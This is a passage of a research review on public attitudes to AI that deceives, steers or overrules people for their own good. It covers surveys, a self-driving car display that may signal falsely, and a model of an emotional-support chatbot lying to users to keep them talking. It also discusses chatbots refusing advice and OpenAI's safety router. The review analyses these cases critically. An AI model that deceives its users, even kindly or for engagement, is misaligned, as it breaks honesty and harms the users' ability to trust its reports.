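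Cruz and colleagues report no difference in acceptance between human and robot deceivers in the text surveys, although the table shows acceptance 10 points lower for robots in both risky lessons and 20 points lower in games with a child. These gaps may not mean much, because acceptance of the swimming story rose from 18% to 33% between the second and third surveys, even though it had no video and was presented in the same words both times. Either the videos of the other stories changed how people read this one, or samples of about 80 people can differ that much by chance. The reasons people gave also varied between surveys. In the second, 38% of those opposed to lying about the pills wrote that a robot must always tell the truth, but only 4% wrote something similar in the third.

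The surveys' story about pills is the most relevant to Ruth. Acceptance of the lie was low, mostly because participants thought it would hurt the learner. Someone who wrongly believes that she sorts her pills well may take the wrong dose. This is evidence that people reject harmful lies even when the motive is kind, but it doesn't show what they would think of a lie that really improved someone's health.

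The experiments lack an obvious case, a competent adult who benefits from a machine's lie, since Maria cannot use the truth and the pill sorter badly needs it. Cruz and colleagues mention a rehabilitation system that comes closer. Brewer and colleagues designed it to show patients that they were exerting less effort than they really were. The patients, who did not know about the deception at the time, tried harder and had better results. Asking such patients afterwards whether they minded would be more informative than another survey of people reading about hypothetical robots.

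### Who gets the blame

In the experiment by Sarkadi and colleagues, participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible each party would be if the deception came to light. The person or organisation that benefited from the deception received about half a point less blame when the deceiver was an AI system rather than a human. The AI system received 0.3 points less blame than a human deceiver, but this difference was not statistically significant.

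The researchers attribute the reduction to the way people weigh intentions and duties, but a difference in the questions offers a simpler explanation. Participants who read about an AI system also rated how responsible its developers were, while those who read about a human rated only two parties. People could give every party the full 10 points, but some may still have divided the blame between them. A fair comparison would include a third party in the human case too, such as the agency that trained the deceiver.

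Rosero and colleagues asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, and the answers depended strongly on the story. For the secret filming, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house and only 32 said nobody else was involved. For the lie to Maria, 132 people said nobody else was involved, 36 named a programmer or developer, and just 4 named her family or whoever had provided the robot. Participants seem to have looked for a human culprit when a human had an obvious selfish motive. If so, strangers would probably not blame Ruth's daughter much for buying an assistant that tells her mother kind lies.

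Some researchers worry that this encourages people to have machines lie for them. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* cites Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, who argue that acting through an AI system weakens the social pressure that normally restrains unethical behaviour. In their experiments, students who received harsh feedback while studying blamed a programmed agent less than an avatar they believed a person controlled.

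*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. People behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and AI systems carried out unethical instructions more often than humans did. Built-in safeguards were inadequate. Many participants afterwards wanted to go back to doing the tasks themselves, so some may have been uneasy about delegating them to AI. The experiments studied dishonesty in general, not well-meant lies.

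### Warnings and trust

A company that uses well-meant deception could tell users in general terms that its product may sometimes mislead them for their own benefit. A small experiment with self-driving cars suggests that such a warning could do harm even if the product does not then mislead them.

Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied displays on the outside of self-driving cars that tell other road users what the car intends to do. Their scenario is a junction where a human driver wants to turn left across the path of a self-driving car going straight on. Both may hesitate or both may go, which is dangerous. The researchers modelled the encounter as a signalling game, in which one side sends a message that may be false and the other decides how to respond. One kind of helpful deception works as follows:

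1. The car calculates that it would be best to go first and let the human driver wait.
2. It displays a message that it wants to yield.
3. The driver still prefers to wait. Because she expects the car to slow down, she brakes harder in order to stay behind it.
4. The car goes through first, and the gap between the two vehicles is larger than it would have been.

The plan depends on the driver turning down the offer. If she believes the display and turns, the deception could cause a collision, so the researchers stress that failed deceptions must be avoided. They calculated that a successful deception could have improved safety in 40 of 484 recorded encounters (8.3%). In 28 of these, the car would have gone first. In the other 12, it would have pretended to go first and then let the driver through.

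They then put 24 licensed drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver met the car three times, once without a display, once with a display that was always truthful, and once with a display that followed the signalling game and might be deceptive. The researchers had warned 12 of the drivers that the display might give false information. After each drive with a display, the drivers rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

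| | Truthful display | Display that might deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers without a warning | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Drivers with a warning | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The warning lowered trust by about 3 points even when the display was completely truthful. When drivers were warned, they and the car also took longer to get through the junction than without the warning, and longer than with no display. Drivers who doubt a display have one more thing to think about and still don't know what the car will do.

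Warning drivers about deception affected their trust far more than using deception did. Liu and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to notice when a car deceives them. But they estimate that a successful deception is possible in only 8% to 14% of encounters, so many drivers may never have seen a false message. The experiment is also weak evidence that deception improves safety. Among drivers without a warning, the average gap between the vehicles was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful display and 3.40 with one that might deceive. The difference between the two displays is tiny for a group of 12. The researchers did not ask the drivers whether they considered deception acceptable, and say that they do not advocate it.

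The effect of the warning agrees with other research on robots. Kantwon Rogers and Ayanna Howard found that people trusted a robot less when it suggested that it could lie, even though they never saw whether it did. Cruz and colleagues note that in most studies, people who discovered a robot's deception trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again, though at least one study found no such effect.

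Disclosing a default, by contrast, seems to do little harm to people's opinion of whoever set it. The difference makes sense, because someone who knows about a default can still believe everything the system tells her. But once Ruth knows her assistant may lie to her for her own good, she has reason to doubt its honest messages too, including a true warning that two of her drugs are dangerous together. General consent might make the lies more acceptable, but the assistant would be less useful to her.

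### Chatbots and the incentive to lie

Experiments on imaginary robots may be a poor guide to how people would react to deception by chatbots, which people now consult about their own feelings, often for months. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort has more to lose from discovering a lie than someone who reads about Maria for five minutes, but may also have more reason to forgive it.

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models the incentives behind such lies, using an emotional-support chatbot whose sole reward is keeping the user talking. Only the chatbot can tell whether the user needs support. She continues only if she thinks the probability that she needs it is at least *x*. If the share of users who need support, *p*, is below *x*, nobody continues unless the chatbot persuades them.

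The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to tell some of the other users the same thing. It can lie to at most a fraction *p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*) of the users who are fine, because with more lies users would no longer act on the message. Suppose that 30 of 100 users need support (*p* = 0.3) and that users continue if the chance that they need it is at least 50% (*x* = 0.5). The chatbot tells the 30 who need support and 30 of the 70 who do not. Everyone who hears the message then has a 50% chance of needing support, so all 60 continue.

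Pahuja and colleagues conclude that these lies increase engagement without making users worse off, but they compare the lying chatbot with one that says nothing. In the example, nobody continues when the chatbot says nothing, which is the right choice for the 70 of 100 users who are fine. With the lying chatbot, 70 users again choose correctly, namely the 30 who need support and continue and the 40 who are fine and stop. With an honest chatbot, all 100 would choose correctly, so the lies deprive users of everything they could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge. Pahuja and colleagues treat honest signals as equivalent to silence, which does not follow from the payoffs in their paper.

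Users who understand their own feelings are harder to fool. In an extension of the model, each user has her own impression of how she is doing. If that impression is right 75% of the time, the chatbot can lie only a third as often, to 10 of the 70 users who are fine. Users who demand stronger evidence before continuing also hear fewer lies.

The model shows how a company could describe its chatbot's lies as harmless or even supportive when the lies are meant to keep people talking. It has no human participants, so it cannot predict how users would react if they learned that they had been fine all along.

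## Surveys on AI that steers, restricts or overrules people

An AI system can control people without deceiving them, as Ruth's phone lock does. Surveys suggest that many people accept AI that monitors or advises them but object to AI that makes the final decision. Few surveys describe an AI system that overrules its own user for that user's good, so much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as robot carers, AI that enforces ethical rules inside companies, and limits on the advice chatbots may give.

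### Predicting which uses of AI people accept

The broadest of these surveys, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant judged 12 uses, drawn at random from either 50 personal or 50 organisational ones, so about 70 people judged each use.

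For each use, participants ticked any of five descriptions they thought applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

The researchers predicted each use's average rating from the share of people who ticked each description. They tested this by leaving out one use at a time and predicting its rating from the other 99. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average ratings, compared with 69.6% for predictions based on risk and benefit alone.

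They also calculated separate weights for 40 personal and 40 organisational uses, leaving out 20 items about how people treat AI itself.

| Description | Weight, personal uses | Weight, organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

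Each weight is the predicted change in the average rating if everyone ticked the description instead of no one. The calculation starts from 3.90 for personal uses, such as a robot that feeds a child and changes its nappies. Of the participants who judged this robot, 86% called it risky, 15% beneficial, 11% dishonest and 78% unnatural, and 47% thought it reduced accountability. The predicted rating is 3.90 − 0.89 + 0.41 − 0.13 − 1.24 − 0.05 = 2.00, close to the actual 1.89.

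Perceived benefit has the largest weight for personal uses, but it is also the description most likely to result from approval rather than cause it. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). Someone who dislikes an idea may deny that it does any good. When the researchers corrected for this by averaging the two groups' perceptions, the five descriptions explained 46.6% of the variance, which is still substantial but only about half the headline figure.

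Several uses on the list come close to paternalism:

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a user's health and booking medical appointments automatically | 4.94 |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 |
| Deciding where a user should live and which home to buy | 4.36 |
| Deciding a user's goals for personal development | 4.22 |
| Tracking everything a user does in order to give better help | 4.00 |
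| Deciding on a user's medical treatment | 3.73 |
| Monitoring breaches of social norms in public places | 3.42 |
| Choosing a user's career and making major life decisions | 3.29 |
| Caring for an elderly parent (robot) | 2.82 |
| Deciding which friends a user should keep | 2.21 |
| Deciding how a user should vote | 2.11 |
| Caring for a child (robot) | 1.89 |

Participants objected to only some of the decisions that AI might make for someone. Similar shares thought it was risky to let AI choose a person's home (60%) or friends (64%). But 51% saw a benefit in letting AI choose a home, while only 11% saw one in letting it choose friends, which 80% called unnatural. By this reasoning, Ruth's assistant would meet less resistance over her pills than over her friendships, even if it meant equally well in both.

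In most of the personal examples, the user has chosen the AI system and can ignore its decisions, so these are cases of delegation, which is easier to accept than paternalism. No AI system on the list overrules its user. In the closest item, participants gave a rating of only 2.64 to forcing one's personal AI to perform tasks it was programmed to refuse. They seem to respect built-in refusals, at least when they don't know what the tasks are.

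No personal use on the list has an AI system misleading its own user, so estimating how people would rate a kind lie stretches the model well beyond its data. The weights in the personal column give a score of 5.46 to a use that everyone considered both dishonest and beneficial, with no other faults, which might suggest that people would welcome such a lie. The nearest examples on the list mislead other people on the user's behalf, and neither was popular. Using AI to make a dating profile more attractive scored 3.23, and using it to improve one's appearance during video calls scored 3.39.

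### Enforcing rules and making them

People may accept more control from AI when it applies rules that humans have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied this role, which they call "moral compliance", in five experiments reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* In four of them, participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically but could make more money by relaxing its standards. Either an AI system or a human executive checked that the company kept to those standards.

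Participants were somewhat more inclined to buy from the company when an AI system, rather than an executive, did the checking. Among 259 people who read about a maker of athletic shoes, intention to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI system and 4.53 with the executive. The gaps were similar for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students. The gap was larger for a bank (5.24 and 4.21), where the score also included how appropriate participants found the checker's actions. Participants suspected the bank's AI system of fewer ulterior motives than its executive (3.02 and 4.36), which statistically accounted for at least part of the gap.

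The study's design favored the AI system, however. The descriptions included financial incentives to cut corners, and in several of them executives' pay depended on profits. This gave participants a specific reason to suspect the executive but not the AI system. An independent human inspector might have done as well as the AI system.

Another experiment, with 601 people, cast some doubt on the explanation. The researchers told half of the participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profits before ethics. They expected this to remove the AI system's advantage, but the gap remained about 0.3 points with or without the information. Nyilasy and colleagues infer that people have a deep-seated belief in human self-interest. Participants still attributed worse motives to the human, which fits this inference but also means that the experiment could not test whether the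 gap persists when people see the motives as equal.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers asked 302 Americans whether an AI system or a human would produce more ethical outcomes when overseeing a clothing company's labour practices, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI system). The average answer was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing external standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. Participants thought AI was better suited to enforcing rules than to making them, but even for enforcement they did not clearly prefer it to a human.

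Their reasons also differed. Lack of ulterior motives came up in 35% of the explanations about enforcement and 18% of those about making rules. The idea that moral questions need a human came up in 33% and 52%, respectively.

These results may carry over to Ruth's phone lock if it applies a rule that she or her doctor has set. They offer less support for an assistant that decides for itself when to lock her out. But the rules in the experiments restrained companies, and people may like impartial enforcement less when it restrains them instead. Ruth may also suspect the company behind the assistant of wanting to sell more pills, even if she believes the software itself has no motives.

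### Who should have the last word

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss survey on how much control humans should keep over seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job candidates to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The survey covered 1,514 people in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. The table gives the share of each answer, averaged across the seven decisions.

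| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

In 2023, about 92% of answers left the final decision to a human, although most of these still gave AI some part in it. Preferences depended on the stakes, and around 40% wanted AI kept out of the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending therapy.

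The share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. Baumann and colleagues link this to the boom in generative AI, but only as an association, since much else can change in 17 months. Acceptance fell even though 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT by 2023, which counts against a simple forecast that familiarity will bring acceptance. In the American survey, people with more experience of AI did find its uses more acceptable, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that use and acceptance may reinforce each other. Another possible explanation is that people who already like AI use it most.

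The survey also leaves open which human should have the last word. In every case except fake news, an institution decides something about a person, and the human in charge would be someone like a doctor, a banker or an official. A lock that only Ruth's doctor can open would keep a human in control, but not Ruth. Respondents who want human oversight might accept it, but those who want people to control their own lives might not.

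### Robots that force treatment on patients

Experiments on nursing robots come closest to the case of an AI overriding a competent adult. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total. Participants read about a doctor who orders a nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. The nurse, a human or an advanced robot, either obeys or refuses out of respect for the patient's autonomy. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, which describes an early version of the research, the nurse who refuses knows the patient can do without the medicine.

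Participants judged both human and robot nurses more favourably when they refused to medicate a patient by force, and found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. *Can robots have morals?*, the University of Helsinki's press summary of the research, goes further than these findings, stating that people accept human nurses who overrule patients.

Later experiments tested several explanations. The same pattern appeared whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, when the patient later died of an unrelated cause, and when a fully automated system supervised the nurse. Distrust of the robot's ability therefore does not seem to fully explain the pattern, although some participants may not have believed that the robot nurse was competent even when the story said so.

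The stories may also make refusal look easy, because forcing medicine on a patient achieves little if he can do without it. Earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, found that people generally consider it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy. But participants' ratings varied with how ill the patient was and whether the robot forced the medicine on him or only repeated its request. Ruth's reminders, even irritating ones, are much closer to repeated requests than to forced medication.

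*Ethics 4.0* (2023), another study of human and robot carers, found that participants saw a carer who respected the patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who decided for the patient's benefit. People might therefore approve of an assistant that accepts a refusal, yet place more trust in one that insists.

Before the experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues had an anthropologist interview 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Autonomy and trust were central to their worries about robots. The interviews are valuable because these residents could plausibly be treated by such robots themselves, whereas most people in the experiments were imagining someone else's treatment.

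### Personalised nudges and toys that read emotions

AI can also steer people more gently through what researchers call a "hypernudge", a nudge that uses personal data to tailor what each person sees and adjusts as they respond. An ordinary nudge would put a calorie label on every sandwich, while a hypernudge might use a customer's blood pressure readings to warn her about salt.

Yamazaki's *An Empirical Study for the Acceptance of Original Nudges and Hypernudges* compared the two among 1,192 people in Japan, many of them students. Half of the answers concerned ordinary nudges, mostly from the list of 15 that Sunstein and colleagues had used in many countries. The other half concerned AI-driven versions, and an introduction explained that the AI would use data such as medical history, income, purchases and phone use. On average, 58% agreed with the ordinary versions and 50% with the AI versions,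 but the differences between individual items were much larger.

| Measure | Ordinary version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie labels | 86% | 51% |
| Campaign against childhood obesity | 79% | 33% |
| Campaign against distracted driving | 68% | 47% |
| Warning labels on unhealthy food | 57% | 64% |
| Security software installed by default | 72% | 77% |
| Subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating | 42% | 55% |

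The campaign against childhood obesity lost the most support. Yamazaki suggests that people did not want AI to use their children's personal data, but did not ask participants why. Concern about personal data cannot be the whole explanation, because the introduction mentioned personal data for every AI version, and four of these were more popular than the ordinary ones. People may also have objected because a personalised campaign tells particular parents that their child is too heavy, while a public one addresses all parents alike.

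The popularity of the AI version of subliminal advertising is odd, since that version combines two things people usually dislike. Yamazaki attributes it to how easily viewers can stop watching customised advertisements. Participants may also have struggled to picture some of the AI versions, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how people would view a real product. The study found no feature that reliably distinguished acceptable hypernudges from unacceptable ones.

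*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) also reports worries about children. It studied British attitudes to technology that tries to detect and respond to people's emotions. The researchers held ten focus groups with 46 people, then surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 adults. One question described a toy that talks with a child, listens for emotion in the child's voice and tries to cheer the child up if they are sad.

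Of the respondents, 38% were comfortable with the toy, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% did not know. But 63% had concerns about what it might say to the child or advise the child to do or think, and 68% had concerns about who could get the emotional data, for example to sell more toys. To say they were comfortable, respondents also had to agree that the toy sounded like fun and that they wished they had owned one, so some who merely tolerated the idea may have said no. The statements about concerns were easier to agree with, since someone can have concerns about a product and still buy it.

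The focus groups help explain the worry about advice. One mother of a nine-year-old said she had managed so far and did not want parenting advice from a toy. Another feared the toy might correct a child according to its own idea of what is right, against the parents' values. The parent buys the toy and the child is its target, and these participants objected to a product that might come between them. A parent who chose the toy's values herself might object much less, as Ruth's daughter might if she set the rules for her mother's assistant.

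The same survey found much stronger opposition to deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) and automated social media accounts that promote political or social causes. 59% were uncomfortable with these and 19% were comfortable. Such tools deceive people for someone else's cause, so the result shows little about attitudes to benevolent steering. Bakir and colleagues found that younger adults were more comfortable than older ones with both these tools and the toy.

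### What people want AI to refuse

Many chatbots restrict their users by declining to answer. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 American adults, found considerable support for limits on the advice chatbots give. YouGov asked whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do certain things.

| Practice | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
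| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% |
| Give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

Majorities in the poll would forbid AI from giving advice on voting and medicine. More people would forbid legal advice than allow it, though they fell short of a majority, and slightly more would allow financial advice than forbid it. Large majorities also opposed some other practices, such as giving instructions for self-harm (86%).

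The phrase "should not be allowed" encourages respondents to think about rules for companies rather than whether a chatbot should turn down a particular person who wants an answer. A ban would have that effect, but respondents may not have pictured Ruth asking whether her dizziness could come from her pills and getting no reply.

YouGov also did not ask respondents for their reasons. Some may think AI gives bad medical advice. Others may think people would misuse good advice, for instance by putting off a visit to the doctor. Some may want limits on voting advice to protect democracy as a whole, which would not be paternalistic. Respondents might also want to protect professionals' jobs, or distrust the companies that make the tools.

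In the American survey of 100 uses, 88% of the participants who judged relying on AI for medical advice without a professional called it risky, 27% thought it reduced accountability and 2% called it dishonest. For relying on AI to decide how to vote, 67% chose risk and 63% chose reduced accountability. People thus seem to object to the medical use mainly because of potential harm, and to the voting use also because they think people should be responsible for their own choices. But "risky" could refer either to the AI being wrong or to a patient misusing a correct answer.

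Answers about money fit the idea that competence matters. In the YouGov poll, 35% of respondents thought they would pick stocks worse than a chatbot, and only 16% thought they would do better. Financial advice was also the only kind of advice in the table that more respondents would allow than forbid.

Even a ban on unreliable advice can be paternalistic. A soft paternalist could support one on the grounds that users cannot tell when the advice is wrong. If a user knows how often the tool is wrong and still wants an answer, refusing to give her one for her own good would be hard paternalism, however bad the tool is.

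A vignette experiment could separate these motives by varying three details at random:

- **Accuracy.** The source's medical answers are right either less often or more often than a family doctor's.
- **The user's knowledge.** She either knows nothing about the error rate, or has read a clear explanation of it and still wants an answer.
- **The source.** The answers come either from an AI tool or from a human helpline with the same record.

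People who distrust AI's competence should drop their objection when the tool is more accurate than a doctor. Soft paternalists should drop theirs when the user understands the risk. Those who would still not let either a person or a machine give an informed user an accurate answer are either hard paternalists or want only doctors to give such advice. Those who would allow the helpline but not the AI tool object to AI in that role, as participants seemed to do with the robot nurse. The researchers would also have to ask participants how accurate they thought the tool was, because people who distrust AI may not believe the story's claim about its accuracy.

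In the YouGov poll, 30% of respondents had used AI for health advice, while 27% thought AI tools should be allowed to give medical information. Some respondents may well want to protect other people from answers they look up themselves, although the difference is within the margin of error and "health advice" may include tips on diet or exercise. Surveys could test this by asking some participants about "people" and others about "you".

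## Public reactions to real systems that overrode or misled people

Most people in these surveys were judging systems they had never used. A few real products and experiments, however, have overridden or misled large numbers of people, who then reacted publicly. Two of these, a car that would not start and a chatbot that switched models, overrode users at least partly for their own good. The other two were covert experiments on Facebook and Reddit. They were done for research, so they were not paternalistic, but they show how people react when they discover a hidden influence.

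### Cars that would not start

In August 1973, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring an ignition interlock in new cars. The engine would start only if the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts or pulled them out by more than four inches.

The interlock increased seat belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a count in six urban areas in which 59% of drivers in interlock cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. In a count in 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%.

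The interlock was also very unpopular. *Safety Sells*, a history of airbags from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, recounts that NHTSA had received over 400 letters by 19 October 1973 and estimated that more than 98% opposed the interlock. The letter writers called it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement of individual rights. Faulty interlocks stranded some drivers, and car dealers complained that the device put off buyers.

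In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the seat belt interlock requirement, and in September the Senate backed a similar measure 64 to 21. *Public Law 93-492* (U.S. Congress, 1974) barred federal standards from requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer, and allowed garages to disable existing ones. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments*, President Gerald Ford (1974) praised the interlock's aim and urged everyone to wear seat belts, but called the device an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

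Both measures also restricted the government's power to require airbags, which carmakers said would add $200 to $300 to the price of a car, so the votes did not reflect only opinions of the interlock. But even the leading opponent of the House measure concentrated on airbags and made little effort to save the interlock.

Many drivers had bypassed the interlock before Congress acted. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, in *Auto Seat Belts*, boasted of having bypassed her own and cited an IIHS finding that 41% of drivers had done the same. That is also the share of drivers without belts in the six-area count, so it may include some who buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled. Belt use in these cars later fell. In a later government survey reported by Automotive Fleet, only 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, not many more than the 24.2% in 1975 models.

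### Speed assistance, alcohol detection and the off switch

The nearest modern equivalent is intelligent speed assistance, which compares a car's speed with the local limit. It can sound a warning, make the accelerator harder to press, or stop the car from going faster. The European Union has required some form of it in all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not require it, but IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024) reports considerable support there.

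The institute surveyed more than 1,800 American drivers, asking each about one of the three types. Safety+Health's *Survey shows passenger vehicle drivers support speed-limiting devices* reports the share who found each type acceptable, and Collision Repair Mag reports the share who would accept it if it turned on automatically at the start of every trip.

| Type | Acceptable | Acceptable if on at every start |
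|---|---|---|
| Warning | 63.8% | nearly 60% |
| Stiffer accelerator | 50% | 51% |
| Speed limiter | 51.5% | 48% |

About half of drivers would therefore accept a car that physically restrains their speed, which is more than the history of the interlock might suggest. But acceptance depended heavily on how far over the limit they could go before the system intervened. According to *ISA in the USA?*, the full report of the survey, majorities accepted intervention at 10 miles per hour over, but only a quarter to a third did at 1 or 2. Many drivers apparently want a limiter to prevent reckless speeding by other people but not their own ordinary speeding.

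An off switch probably makes drivers more accepting, because they have less reason to fight a system they can turn off. The survey is only indirect evidence of this, since it did not describe the same system with and without a switch. Having the system come back on at every start limits the switch's effect, but this seems to have reduced support only a little. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that drivers were 21% more likely to say they would keep the stiffer accelerator on than the limiter. Streetsblog USA's *Survey most drivers want their cars to alert them* (2024) adds that drivers were slightly more accepting if most other cars had such a system too.

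Alcohol detection resembles the interlock more closely, since a car that detects a drunk driver may refuse to move. In 2021 Congress directed regulators to require technology against drunk driving in new cars. An off switch would defeat the purpose, because the drivers who most need the system would be the most likely to turn it off. But the main justification is the danger to others, so someone could support alcohol detection while rejecting paternalism altogether. The same is partly true of speed assistance, but much less true of a driver's own seat belt. If a detector wrongly stopped sober drivers, the complaints would presumably resemble those of 1973.

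### ChatGPT's safety router

In 2025 OpenAI began overriding some ChatGPT users' choice of model. Many of the people who objected were attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The company withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back after protests.

In a blog post on 2 September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer.

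Users noticed the switching on the last weekend of September. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he said that the router applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" and worked message by message, and that the switching was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" was a broader category than the acute distress described in the blog post.

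Paying customers resented not getting the model they had selected. Users also complained that they could not turn the router off and that it was unclear when it had switched models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their work and their tolerance for risk. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user writing as lex-au, contrasts the practice with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to treat adult users like adults.

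OpenAI had disclosed the policy in general terms, but few people read company blog posts, and someone who had chosen GPT-4o from a menu would assume it was answering. A short notice on each redirected message would have removed the objection about secrecy without weakening the safeguard much.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, offers the most detailed evidence of what GPT-4o's defenders wanted. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the social network X, dated between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand:

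- 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility
- 42% wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored
- 21% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing and safety restrictions
- 20% wanted more control over which model they used

Posts against interventions often argued that the substitute was not equivalent (39%) or praised GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers (30%). Only 15% appealed to users' rights, compared with 50% of posts that demanded more control. A post could make more than one demand. Much of the anger at routing was therefore about getting a worse answer, and a better substitute might have reduced it. These percentages are provisional because Wu had not yet checked the classification of demands against human judgments.

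Other users treated choice as a principle. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the August protests, describes posts by people who valued an AI service partly for how much control it gave its users.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Four days later it removed the version that outside developers had used to get the model's latest behaviour. The retirement ended the dispute over routing users away from GPT-4o, though users could make the same complaint about any other model. Less is documented about how OpenAI routes sensitive conversations in late 2026 than about how the practice began.

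### The case for switching models

OpenAI had serious reasons to intervene. Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some of OpenAI's models had repeatedly affirmed users' delusions instead of redirecting the conversation. A teenage boy had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit.

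A suicidal crisis is a standard case for soft paternalism because the person's choice may not be substantially voluntary. Someone in crisis is also unlikely to open a menu and pick the safest model. A user who is rerouted needlessly gets an unwelcome reply, which is far less serious than the risk that someone may die if the router fails to act. An off switch would appeal most to the users who were most attached to the original model, and some of them may be at greatest risk.

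Users' attachment may be part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, users' protests come partly from that tuning, which makes them weaker evidence of what is good for users. This argument needs limits, because a company could use it to dismiss any complaint from a customer who likes its product.

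The case is stronger still for children, since few of the adults who demanded to choose their own model would argue that a 13-year-old has the same right. In its September post, OpenAI promised to let parents link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over. Rules for age-appropriate answers would be on by default, and parents could turn off memory and chat history. They would also be notified if the system detected that their child was in acute distress. The company introduced parental controls at the end of the month. Some teenagers may confide less in a chatbot that could alert their parents, but parents cannot help with a crisis they never learn about.

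More than 90 doctors in 30 countries, including psychiatrists and paediatricians, had contributed to OpenAI's research on how models should behave in mental health contexts. The company's tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate with hostile prompts. These results are good reasons to prefer a reasoning model in a crisis, but they do not show that people in distress fared better after being switched to one.

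The safety argument also supports overriding users who show signs of acute distress much better than it supports redirecting every emotional message. Far more people write about a break-up or a parent's death than are in danger, and an adult who is only sad can usually still decide whom to talk to. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a commercial reason to redirect a broad range of messages, since a missed crisis would cost it much more than an irritated customer.

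### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

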